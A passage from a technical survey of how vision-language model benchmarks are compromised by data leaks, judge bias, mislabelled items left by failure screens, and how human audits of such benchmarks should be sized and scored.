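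They also found a serious fault in the collections that other researchers use to test such detectors. These collections contain images that a model trained on and images that it didn't. In one collection, a simple classifier with access to the images but not the model separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.1%, while the best published detector reached 94.2%. The groups evidently differed in some visible way, such as when or how the images were made, so a detector could succeed by using that difference rather than any sign that the model had memorized the images. Emelyanov and colleagues therefore split their own 18 Russian-language datasets at random.

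FiMMIA has narrower uses than readers might infer from its AUC. The AUC figures all come from models that its developers had fine-tuned with LoRA. The tool also needs the loss on each item, which is often unavailable for proprietary models. One dataset took about ten hours on a single GPU.

FiMMIA's verdicts also differ from MM-Detect's. Emelyanov and colleagues compared the two on four models and three English benchmarks and reported almost complete agreement. But if a leak is defined as more than 10% of items flagged by FiMMIA, or a negative Δ in MM-Detect, the two methods agree in only seven of the 12 cases, with a kappa of 0.12. For LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, FiMMIA flagged 21% of the items, but the model did slightly better after MM-Detect's shuffle. This uncertainty also affects the experiments on generators, because leaks in human-made tests distort the measure of self-bias in *SILENCER*.

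### When training data and test share a pipeline

These detectors test whether a model has memorized particular items, so they can't detect a link between training data and test that involves no shared items. VC-IFEval, the test of visual constraints, has such a link and may have an image leak as well. Its photographs come from ALLaVA, Visual Genome and LLaVA-Instruct-150k, which are widely used for training. Visual Genome, for example, has detailed annotations of the objects in each picture and how they relate. A model trained on these annotations may have some idea of where the people and vehicles are in a test photograph, even though the constraints are new to it. He et al. also drew their training images from the same three collections, and they describe no step to keep the test photographs out.

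They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from their own pipeline and, for comparison, on data from MM-IFEngine, whose constraints mostly concern the text of the response. The instruction sets contain model answers to imitate, and the preference sets pair a better response with a worse one:

| Training data | VC-IFEval | MM-IFEval | IFEval (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
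| Own pipeline, instructions | 63.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| Own pipeline, preferences | 66.1 | 55.8 | 70.1 |
| MM-IFEngine, instructions | 60.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MM-IFEngine, preferences | 61.2 | Not reported | Not reported |

Training on the pipeline's own instructions added 5.7 points on VC-IFEval, and training on MM-IFEngine's instructions added 2.8. About half of the 5.7-point gain therefore came from practice that either set provides. The remaining 2.9 points correspond to fewer than nine of the 300 items, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

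One explanation is that the model learned to follow visual constraints. The pipeline's training items involve counting chairs, comparing crowds and describing the left half of a picture, while MM-IFEngine's mostly don't involve such tasks. This practice should help on any test with visual constraints, whoever wrote it. The small gains on MM-IFEval and IFEval don't count against this explanation, because those tests mostly measure something else.

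The other possibility is that the model learned patterns specific to the pipeline. The pipeline uses the same prompts, 18 task templates and ten types of constraint to generate both the training data and the test. A model could learn to address each constraint in turn, to mention the lighting when a constraint concerns mood, and to name both foreground and background when one requires a comparison. GPT-4o might then pass more of the model's responses even if the model reads the photographs no better than before. Scores on four general image tests show no clear improvement in reading images. After training on the pipeline's instructions, the model lost 1.1 to 1.6 points on three tests and gained 0.4 on the fourth.

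A further experiment suggests that the gains came mainly from learning to address the constraints, not from reading images better. He and colleagues varied how they produced the worse responses in the preference data. When the model that wrote them was given none of the visual constraints, training raised the VC-IFEval score to 68.8. When it was given the constraints but no image, the score reached only 59.3. The 68.8 also exceeds the 67.3 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the much larger model that wrote the better responses. The trained model may therefore have learned what this test rewards, although addressing every constraint is also a real part of following instructions.

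Testing the model on visual constraints from another source, such as the 400 human-written instructions in *MIA-Bench*, would separate the two explanations. An equally large gain there would mean the model learned the skill, and no gain would mean it learned patterns specific to the pipeline. It most likely learned some of both.

### Judges that favour their students

A judge can share habits with a model's training data too. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied text-only judges scoring models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against each other on two established sets of questions.

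Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge, and let Mᵢ be the average of that student's win rates under the two judges. The preference leakage score for the pair is

½ [(W(i, i) − Mᵢ)/Mᵢ + (W(j, j) − Mⱼ)/Mⱼ].

In one comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred their own student when judging. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini did, an average of 45.95%. Having its own teacher as judge raised its win rate by 19.9% relative to that average. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%.

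Across both sets of questions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). All the high scores involve Gemini, so it may have been the main source of the bias. A comparison with human verdicts on 100 questions supports this, as Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite their near-zero scores. If they have similar preferences, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, which would keep the score low.

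The bias weakened as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
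| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written each answer for 82.4% of answers, so the students had picked up detectable traits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score also fell, from 23.6% to 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of responses instead of writing answers for the students to imitate.

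This study used no images, but the conditions for the same bias are common in image tests. GPT-4o is often the judge, and VLMs often train on text written by GPT models, such as GPT-4V's descriptions in ALLaVA. However, preference leakage is a poor explanation for VC-IFEval's training gains, because a Qwen model wrote the responses and GPT-4o marked the test.

### Why fresh items are only a partial defence

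New photographs with new questions prevent whole-item, text and image leaks, at least until someone publishes them. LiveXiv uses recent scientific papers for this reason, and *MMBench-Live* (2026) is a continuously updated benchmark. A lower score on a fresh test doesn't prove that the old test had leaked, because the new items may be harder. The image classifier in *FiMMIA* shows how easily two batches of material can differ.

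Using new test material does not remove the effect of shared habits. In the text-only experiments, the judges favoured their students even on questions from different collections than the training prompts. The score was no lower when the judge's influence came through answers to different prompts (22.3%) than through answers to the same ones (19.3%). Likewise, if He and colleagues ran their pipeline on newly taken photographs, the items would have the same templates and types of constraint, so a model trained on the pipeline's data would probably keep its advantage.

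To remove that advantage, a builder has to change who writes and marks the test. People or an unrelated pipeline could write some of the items, with separate scores for each source. The judge should come from a model family that wrote none of the tested models' training data, but builders can rarely confirm this because developers seldom disclose what they trained on. A builder could also correct the judge's verdicts afterwards. Li and colleagues estimated GPT-4's bias towards its students from held-out examples similar to those being judged, then adjusted its verdicts. This reduced the gap between its errors in the students' favour and its errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but the measurement relied on human verdicts.

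## Audits of what automatic filters leave in benchmarks

Fresh items also have to be hard enough to separate the best models. Builders often ensure this with a failure screen, which keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong. Such a screen, like the one used for ChineseSimpleVQA, keeps wrongly labelled items along with the hard ones.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much this raises the share of wrong labels. The main evidence comes from image classification, because Guo needed a large test set that people had already rechecked. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and two teams have relabelled all of it. In the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, meaning that annotators did not find the labelled class in the picture. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the photographs and counted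 the wrong labels among the photographs that each screen kept.

The mildest filters keep every photograph that a single classifier gets wrong. With ResNet-50, an older network, that is about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those have a wrong label. When all 66 classifiers have to fail, only 1,892 photographs (3.8%) remain, and 61% of those have a wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have correctly named a different one. Only 11% are the hard cases a benchmark builder wants, with a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 classifiers recognises.

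The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the photographs, so the exact error rates depend on which one is used. By the older relabelling, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% of the labels that survive the strictest screen.

### Why wrong labels pile up

Take a set of N images in which a share π have a wrong label. If a share c of the wrongly labelled images survive the screen, there are πcN of them among the survivors. If a share f of all images survive, there are fN survivors in total. The error rate among the survivors is therefore

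θ = πc/f.

The rate goes up whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general. For the screen with 66 classifiers, θ is 0.61, π is 0.111 and f is 0.038, so c is 0.61 × 0.038/0.111, or about 21%. Scaled to 10,000 images, the result is:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 1,110 | 8,890 | 10,000 |
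| All 66 classifiers fail | 232 | 148 | 380 |
| Share that survives | 20.9% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

A wrongly labelled image is about 12 times as likely to survive the filter as a correctly labelled one. The filter still removes nearly four fifths of the wrongly labelled images, because at least one classifier predicts the wrong label. Classifiers can make these predictions because they learned from labels that probably contain the same confusions.

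A strict failure screen thus works much like a tool for finding label errors. Guo instead ranked the images by the probability the classifiers gave to the label and kept as many of the lowest-ranked images as the screen had kept. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% were also in the screen's set.

### A curve that works on some screens

Across 462 filters of different kinds, the error rate, meaning the share of kept images with a wrong label, depended mainly on how many images the filter kept. Each time the share of images kept halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted a curve to filters built from one family of classifiers and used it to predict the error rates of filters built from two other families. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each family. Guo also tested the curve on the rule behind ImageNet-D, a published set that keeps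 images four models get wrong. Applied to ImageNet's own photographs, that rule keeps 10.8% of them, and 41.4% of those have a wrong label. The curve predicted 41.5%.

For the rule behind ImageNet-A, another published set, the curve predicted that 60.4% of the surviving images would have wrong labels, but the measured figure was 24.1%. ImageNet-A restricts the classifier to 200 of the 1,000 classes, which rules out confusions with the other 800. Those confusions are about as common for correctly labelled images as for wrongly labelled ones, so the restriction leaves far fewer images but hardly changes the share with wrong labels. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% of the images survived instead of 2.3%, and the error rate was 28%, close to the curve's prediction for that case. A multiple-choice question restricts the answers much further, so the curve is probably a poor guide to screens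 on multiple-choice tests.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the curve was off in the other direction, by 10.1 points on average. Only 0.8% of the labels are wrong, or about 80 in 10,000. One of the strictest screens let through 13 pictures, seven of which had a wrong label. So about 9% of the wrongly labelled pictures survived, compared with 0.06% of the correctly labelled ones. Few correctly labelled pictures survived because the classifiers were so accurate that they almost never all got one wrong. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs, 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, compared with the 46% that the curve predicted.

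The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying for builders who screen with today's VLMs. Even when a pool contains few faulty items, they can make up a large share of the items models fail if the models rarely fail sound ones. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, the share of a model's mistakes that involved wrong labels also rose with its accuracy, from 18% for the old AlexNet to 42% for the best model.

### Two published sets, checked

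ImageNet-Hard keeps images that the classifier CLIP gets wrong in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the set comes from ImageNet, so Guo could match those images to the relabelled originals, and found that ImageNet-Hard accepts no correct answer for 32% of them. The other half consists mostly of sketches and of photographs from ObjectNet. In a sample from this half, one annotator who saw no model output judged the label wrong for 41% of the 143 images that could be decided.

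ImageNet-A had a much lower error rate. The same annotator found wrong labels on 14 of the 140 images they could judge, or 10%, which is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. After the screen, people selected images that clearly showed a single object, which probably removed many of the errors. The estimate is rough because the annotator could not decide on another 60 images.

Two strong VLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked labels as well, and an image counted as mislabelled when both said so:

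| Images | Wrong labels that the judges caught | Judges' flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 47% | 68% |
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all miss | 66% | 83% |
| ImageNet images that pass ImageNet-Hard's screen | 72% | 90% |
| ImageNet-Hard, sources other than ImageNet | 65% | 84% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 33% |

On ImageNet-A, the judges caught one of the 14 labels that the annotator marked wrong. The annotator could have been mistaken, but never called a correct label wrong on 30 test images with known answers, so most of the 14 are likely to be real errors. The sample is small, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the judges catch fewer than half of such errors.

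A benchmark builder would not have predicted this result from the judges' validation. The judges had passed that validation on ImageNet images, and when Guo used their error rates from it to correct their verdicts on ImageNet-A, the estimated share of wrong labels was between 0% and 3%. A judge's measured accuracy on one kind of image is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

Correcting the many wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard changes the scores less than the number of errors might suggest. On the half that comes from ImageNet, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the correct classes were added to the accepted answers, but this method still gives credit for matching a wrong label. On the images that contain any ImageNet class, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when the classes that people had found were the only accepted answers. The corrected labels showed that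 26% of the model's apparent mistakes were right and 13% of its apparent successes were wrong, and these changes nearly cancelled out. The top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

A test made of items that automatic filters leave stays hard after the items are checked. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and 42% of them had a wrong label. Both relabellings confirmed only 444 as showing just the labelled class. On those photographs, 36 other models averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

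### A smaller check on visual questions

Guo also ran a check with VLMs on VQA v2, a later version of the original visual question answering dataset. Each question has answers from ten people, and the most common one is the official answer. No one has verified these answers, so Guo counted an answer as disputed when fewer than half of the ten people gave it. Of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. Six VLMs all failed 13.4% of the questions, and the median share of disputed answers among those was 66%. By the formula, the screen kept 46.5% of the disputed questions and 5.6% of the others.

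The ImageNet curve predicted the results of these screens to within 1.6 points on average, though the error grew to 7.9 points under VQA's own, more lenient scoring rule. A disputed answer may also be reasonable. One surviving question asks why an animal has a stripe. One person in ten gave the official answer, "photoshop", while others said "painted", "hybrid" and "birth defect". The screen found a bad question here, but "photoshop" may still be correct.

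AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, is an exception. Guo expected more disagreement in AdVQA than in VQA v2 but found less (10.5% against 19.2%). AdVQA kept a question only if at least two people judged that it could be answered from the image. As with ImageNet-A, having people check the items a model failed on seems to have removed most of the flawed ones, although Guo offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

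### Questions that gain nothing from the image

Blind filters, such as LiveXiv's, address a different fault by trying to remove questions that can be answered without the image. MMStar's builders used language models to filter its questions this way. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, checked what was left by running three VLMs (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and GPT-5-nano) on MMStar's 1,500 questions with and without the images. On each of 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly without the image as with it.

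Many ties between results with and without the image happen by chance, so ties on a fifth of MMStar's questions don't show that the images are unnecessary there. Suppose that one model gets 60% of questions right with the image and 30% without it, and that the two results are independent. It will be right both times on 18% of the questions (0.6 × 0.3) and wrong both times on 28% (0.4 × 0.7), so the image will appear to make no difference on 46% of them.

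Degtiarev and colleagues used a permutation test to find the chance rate for their own models. They left each question's with-image result in place, shuffled the blind results among the questions, and counted the ties. The three models' blind results for a question moved together, which preserved each model's overall blind accuracy and any tendency of the models to succeed or fail on the same questions. The shuffle broke only the link between a question's blind and with-image results. The share of ties averaged 17.0% over 999 shuffles and never reached 20.2%.

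The raw share is 3.2 points, or 48 questions, above what would be expected by chance. This excess is steadier than the raw share itself. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the raw share rose as high as 34.4% because two models tie more easily than three, while the excess stayed between 3.2 and 7.7 points.

The excess still doesn't mean that 48 questions can be answered from text alone. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, which could happen because a question was too hard for them or because its reference answer was wrong. All three answered correctly without the image on only 26 questions. But GPT-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when the image was missing, so a model that guessed more often might have revealed more questions that are answerable from text. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points)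 and mathematics (6.6 points), where knowledge can most easily replace the picture, and there was none in coarse perception.

### When models agree against the label

Degtiarev and colleagues also used the same runs to look for label errors. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it wasn't the reference answer. These cases were most common in the perception categories, where they made up as much as 14.4% of questions. An earlier version of the software had filled in missing model answers from the answer key, which hid all but 12 of these cases.

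Three models' agreement on an answer doesn't prove that the label is wrong. When two of these models were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Suppose that a test has perfect labels and that three models all fail the same 200 questions. If each model picked one of the three wrong options independently and at random, all three would pick the same one on about 22 questions. If each pair instead agreed on 70% of the questions, all three would have to agree on at least 55% of them, or 110 questions, even though every label is correct.

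Some of the measured agreement must come from label errors, where the "wrong" option the models share is actually right, so 64–74% overstates how often they make the same mistake. Only a human check can separate label errors from shared mistakes, so Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions candidates for review. The same limit applies to filters that accept a reference because a second model agrees with it.

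### Cleaning 33 datasets at once

*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, applies both kinds of filter to 33 existing image datasets. The team first ran 27 VLMs, most with between one and ten billion parameters, on the questions without the images. Over 70% of VQA v2 questions could be answered without the image. One asks for the colour of a toilet, which a model can guess because most toilets are white. Another, from a diagram dataset, asks how many stages a mosquito's development has, which a model can answer from general knowledge of biology.

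That figure isn't comparable to the 3.2 points for MMStar, because it includes lucky guesses. The team discarded an open-ended question if even one of the 27 models answered it blind. If each model had an independent 5% chance of guessing the answer, at least one would succeed on 75% of the questions (1 − 0.95²⁷). Models tend to make the same guesses, so the real effect is smaller, but showing that some model can guess an answer is still much weaker than showing that a model usually can. This hardly matters for the team's purpose, since they had more questions than they needed and could lose some good ones.

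To find faulty items, the team took those that all 27 models got wrong and had GPT-5.2 examine each one with the reference answer in view. They discarded an item if GPT-5.2 found it wrongly labelled, ambiguous or too blurred to answer. This removed 17.2% of ChartQA Pro (difficult chart questions), 24.3% of MMMU-Pro (exam questions) and 42.07% of the spatial reasoning items. The abstract describes the discarded spatial reasoning items as mislabelled or ambiguous, but the team removed most of them because the image resolution was too low.

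The method relies on Guo's finding that unanimous failure is a sign of a bad label, so a wrong reference reaches GPT-5.2 only if no model matches it. If each of the 27 models had an independent 5% chance of matching a wrong reference, GPT-5.2 would examine only a quarter of them. On ImageNet, the 66 classifiers unanimously missed just 21% of the wrongly labelled images. A second weakness is that the judge could see the answer it was checking, as Claude could in LiveXiv.

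A later step in *DatBench* may catch some of the remaining errors. For each item, the team computed the correlation between getting that item right and a model's overall score. A negative correlation means that weaker models did better on the item than stronger ones, and the team gave these items the lowest priority when choosing a smaller test. They attribute negative correlations to clues in the text, sensitivity to prompts and leaks, but a wrong reference answer that only weak models match would also produce one.

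### One question in ten

POPE, a widely used test of whether VLMs invent objects, has 9,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The answers come from COCO, an older photograph collection in which people had marked 80 kinds of object. A rule turned those marks into questions and answers, so the errors in POPE are human ones.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, audited POPE's labels while building their own test. At least 27 of their 30 models answered against the label on 340 POPE questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these questions without seeing the labels or the models' answers, and disagreed with the label on 296. It also disagreed on 5 of 92 randomly chosen questions (5.4%) from POPE and a similar group of tests. Applying that rate to the 8,660 POPE questions it had not examined, and adding the 296, gives an estimated disagreement rate of 8.5% for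 all of POPE. Some of the disputed labels are ambiguous rather than wrong, as when a table is hidden under plates.

More than half of that estimate comes from the five random questions, so most of the faulty labels would be ones that the models had not flagged by near-unanimous disagreement. Because there are only five, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, which puts the total between roughly 5% and 15%.

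A full human check exists, and it supports the estimate. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on each answer:

| Answer in POPE | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Half of the questions have the answer "yes". Across all questions, 5.5% of labels are wrong and about another 9% are ambiguous. Wrong "yes" labels include a scooter marked as a motorcycle and parsley marked as broccoli. Wrong "no" labels mostly involve things the original annotators missed, such as people behind glass.

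Correcting these labels changed the ranking completely, unlike on ImageNet-Hard. POPE's main score is the F1 for "yes" answers, which balances precision and recall. By this score, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first of 17 models to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The rankings before and after correction were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation that works out at 0.005 when averaged over POPE's three versions.

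The difference arises because POPE's scores were very close to begin with, with 12 models within 1.4 points, and because nearly all its label errors are wrong "yes" labels. These errors favour models that say "yes" readily. InternVL2.5-26B said "yes" to 54% of the questions, compared with 46% for Ovis2-4B, which moved up from third to first. Part of the change comes from the new mix of answers, since only about 43% of the corrected answers are "yes" and false alarms therefore weigh more heavily in F1. Still, the effect of label errors on the order of models depends on whether they favour a particular answering habit, so a benchmark builder can't assume from ImageNet-Hard that the order will stay the same.

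Correcting the labels also removes many apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers easy image questions after a single look and passes on the rest. On POPE, 234 of its quick answers did not match the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these answers were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56, about a quarter, were still wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

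Questions written by experts can also contain many errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of difficult academic questions, screened to include only those that models at the time failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a text-only study, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. There is no matching set of unscreened questions, so it's unclear how much the screening contributed to these errors.

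For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new text and image questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, four attempts at each question and kept the question if any attempt failed. This failure screen is very mild, because with 20 attempts in all, a question that models get wrong only 5% of the time still has a 64% chance of being kept.

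Each question also had to pass a review on three criteria: the task and the failure had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to solve the task without special knowledge, and the failure had to look absurd for a model of that ability. The last criterion in effect checks the reference answer, because a reviewer has to decide that a model's answer is wrong to call it absurd. Each question used became the seed for a family of four similar prompts, which gave 544 prompts in 136 families.

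The scores also provide a check on the references. The five best models answer 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, so at most a few per cent of the references can be wrong, unless the models make the same mistakes. Because the test is easy, this limit is tighter than any score on ImageNet-Hard could provide.

Even so, a few wrong reference answers would matter, because Kelly and colleagues' main measure, consistency, requires a model to succeed on all the variants in a family. The best model does so for 92.4% of families. Five wrong reference answers in five different families would affect less than 1% of the prompts, but a model that answered those prompts correctly would lose 3.7 points on this measure, nearly half of the best model's shortfall from 100%. Visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers on the test, so the reference answers for the image prompts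 are the most worth rechecking.

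## What human audits can establish

Rechecking the references for those image prompts would be a human audit. Its value would depend on choices the auditors make before they look at any pictures, such as which cases to check and whether the checkers should see the model's answer.

### Which cases people check

A random sample gives an estimate of how many items in the whole benchmark are faulty. A sample of suspicious items turns up more faults per hour of work, but its error rate applies only to items that are suspicious in the same way. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia et al., 2026) studies cases in which a larger VLM does worse than a smaller one from the same family. The researchers drew 1,300 questions that the smaller model had answered correctly and the larger one had not. Three of them labelled 127 of these questions and, by majority vote, judged 15.7% of the 127 to be badly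 annotated or ambiguous. This share is probably higher than in the eight benchmarks as a whole, because the sample included only questions that the larger model got wrong.

An auditor can find faults and estimate their overall rate by checking every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 100 are flagged and 40 of those turn out to be wrong. If the auditor also checks 90 of the other 900 and finds three wrong, that suggests about 30 wrong among the 900, so the estimate for the whole test is 40 + 30 = 70, or 7%. Nearly half of that estimate is based on three items, so the auditor should use any spare time to check more unflagged ones.

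Checking items is also different from checking a judge's verdicts. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether VLMs would answer from an image or from a false sentence about it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and reference answers, GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and one author audited 719 of the verdicts. If Gemini had wrongly given "sugar" as the reference answer for an image of salt, the judge and the auditor would both have marked "salt" wrong, and the audit would have recorded an agreement. Lai and Huang acknowledge that their audit takes the reference answers as given.

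### Blind labels and approvals

The auditor of those 719 verdicts could see the judge's label for each one, and accepted 718 and reversed none. The remaining verdict was for a blank response, which counted as ambiguous.

Another of Lai and Huang's checks makes this near-perfect result look less certain. A judge that was not told which sentence had accompanied the image gave the same score as the original judge on 90.2% of 1,799 responses. At that rate, it would have scored about 70 of the 719 responses differently. Scores could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so two different scores cannot both be exactly right. Either the original judge was right in nearly all of those cases, or the auditor approved some scores they would not have assigned on their own.

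This does not test whether seeing a label sways people, because the auditor also saw the image and may have considered a half-point difference acceptable. A proper experiment would randomly split annotators into two groups, give both the same cases, and show only one group the model's labels, some of them deliberately wrong. If the group that saw the labels caught 60% of the planted errors and the group that worked blind caught 85%, the 25-point difference would measure the effect of seeing the labels.

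Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors an ordinary audit misses. Auditors who catch 30 of 50 planted errors probably miss about 40% of the real ones, so if they find 15 real errors, the total is probably at least 25.

Blind labelling takes longer, and with open-ended answers someone has to decide whether two differently worded labels mean the same thing. People also make mistakes that a model's answer would expose, such as miscounting people in a crowd. A sensible compromise is to have people label each case first, then show them the model's answer and let them reconsider, recording both their original and final labels.

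### When the annotators disagree

Saxena and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions and pictures that people had posted on Korean websites. They used a stricter rule, dropping an item if any annotator flagged it. This human review and later rounds of revision reduced the test from 1,040 items to 653.

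The choice of rule can change the result of an audit a great deal. Suppose that each annotator flags 60% of faulty items and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If 10% of the items are faulty, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Error rate the audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
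| Majority of three | 65% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 22.2% |

The strict rule removes nearly all the faulty items, so it suits a benchmark builder with items to spare. But more than half of the items it flags are sound, so it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. The majority rule flags few sound items but misses a third of the faulty ones. No rule corrects an error that every annotator makes, such as overlooking the pedestrian behind the van.

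### How many cases are enough

In the VC-IFInstruct check, 84% of 200 samples were valid. The uncertainty in such a figure is usually expressed as a 95% interval, and the Wilson interval works well even when the share is close to 0% or 100%. For a share p in a sample of n, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.84 and n = 200, it runs from 78.3% to 88.4%, so the share of invalid samples could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%.

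Many audits aim to show that a benchmark has few errors, for example 5% rather than 10%. These are the intervals for samples in which people find exactly those rates:

| Items checked | Interval if 5% are wrong | Interval if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 5.5–17.4% |
| 200 | 2.7–9.0% | 6.6–14.9% |
| 500 | 3.4–7.3% | 7.7–12.9% |

A sample of 100 items is too small to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. A sample of 200 can rule out 10% if people find exactly 5% of the items wrong, but a sample that size will often show 6% or 7% when the true rate is 5%. For an 80% chance of ruling out 10% when the true rate is 5%, the auditor needs about 240 items.

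Comparing two benchmarks takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of items needed from each benchmark is about

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where m is the average of the two rates. For 5% and 10%, this gives about 435 items from each, more than many image benchmarks contain. A small benchmark has a compensating advantage, because checking a large part of it leaves less to estimate. If people check 200 of 300 items, the interval shrinks to about 58% of its usual width, and checking the other 100 removes the sampling error altogether.

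The formulas assume that cases are independent. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write 20 short claims about each training image, half of them deliberately false, and people audited the claims for 250 examples. That is about 5,000 claims, but one blurred picture can cause errors in several of them. With k claims per image and a correlation of r between errors on the same image, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)r. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 5,000 claims to the equivalent of about 1,700 independent ones.

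A confidence interval also doesn't account for differences between annotators. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) had a VLM write training data in five languages, and two people per language checked 200 examples from each dataset. They accepted the content of 92.8% of the German answers to questions about images but only 77.2% of the French ones. The Wilson intervals are roughly 88–96% and 71–83%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have written better answers in German, or the French annotators may have been stricter. Baiamonte and colleagues found that many disagreements concerned borderline matters, such as whether an object was white or grey. Having bilingual annotators check both sets would help separate the two explanations.

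### Why agreement needs a base rate

Lai and Huang also compared the judge with manual labels on 200 GPT-5.1 responses to unusual images with false text. The labels matched 99.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.960. GPT-5.1 was nearly always wrong on this material, so chance agreement would have been about 87.5%. The high kappa means the judge and the person also agreed on the few correct responses.

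A judge can reach the same 99.5% agreement without having shown that it can catch failures. Suppose a person passes all 200 responses and the judge passes 199. Chance agreement is then also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. The judge may be excellent, but a sample with no real failures cannot show whether it would catch one.

Saxena and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sort 1,300 questions into genuine model errors, faulty or ambiguous items, and answers in the wrong format. The two models agreed on 90.8% of the questions, but kappa was only 0.30. Together, these figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 87% by chance, because both put most questions in the first group.

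Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa, which can be low even when two markers rarely differ. For two markers who pass or fail each case, AC1 replaces kappa's term for chance agreement with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases they pass. Baiamonte and colleagues chose AC1 because their annotators accepted nearly everything. Most of their AC1 values were above 0.8.

AC1 has a weakness too, because it can score a judge that passes every response above one that catches half of the failures. In the earlier lopsided set of 100 verdicts, where the judge caught five of the ten failures, kappa was 0.44 and AC1 was 0.88. If the judge had passed all 100 responses, kappa would have fallen to zero, but AC1 would have risen slightly to 0.89. Publishing the four counts behind the agreement figure avoids this problem, because readers can then work out how many failures the judge caught.

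### People and models as auditors

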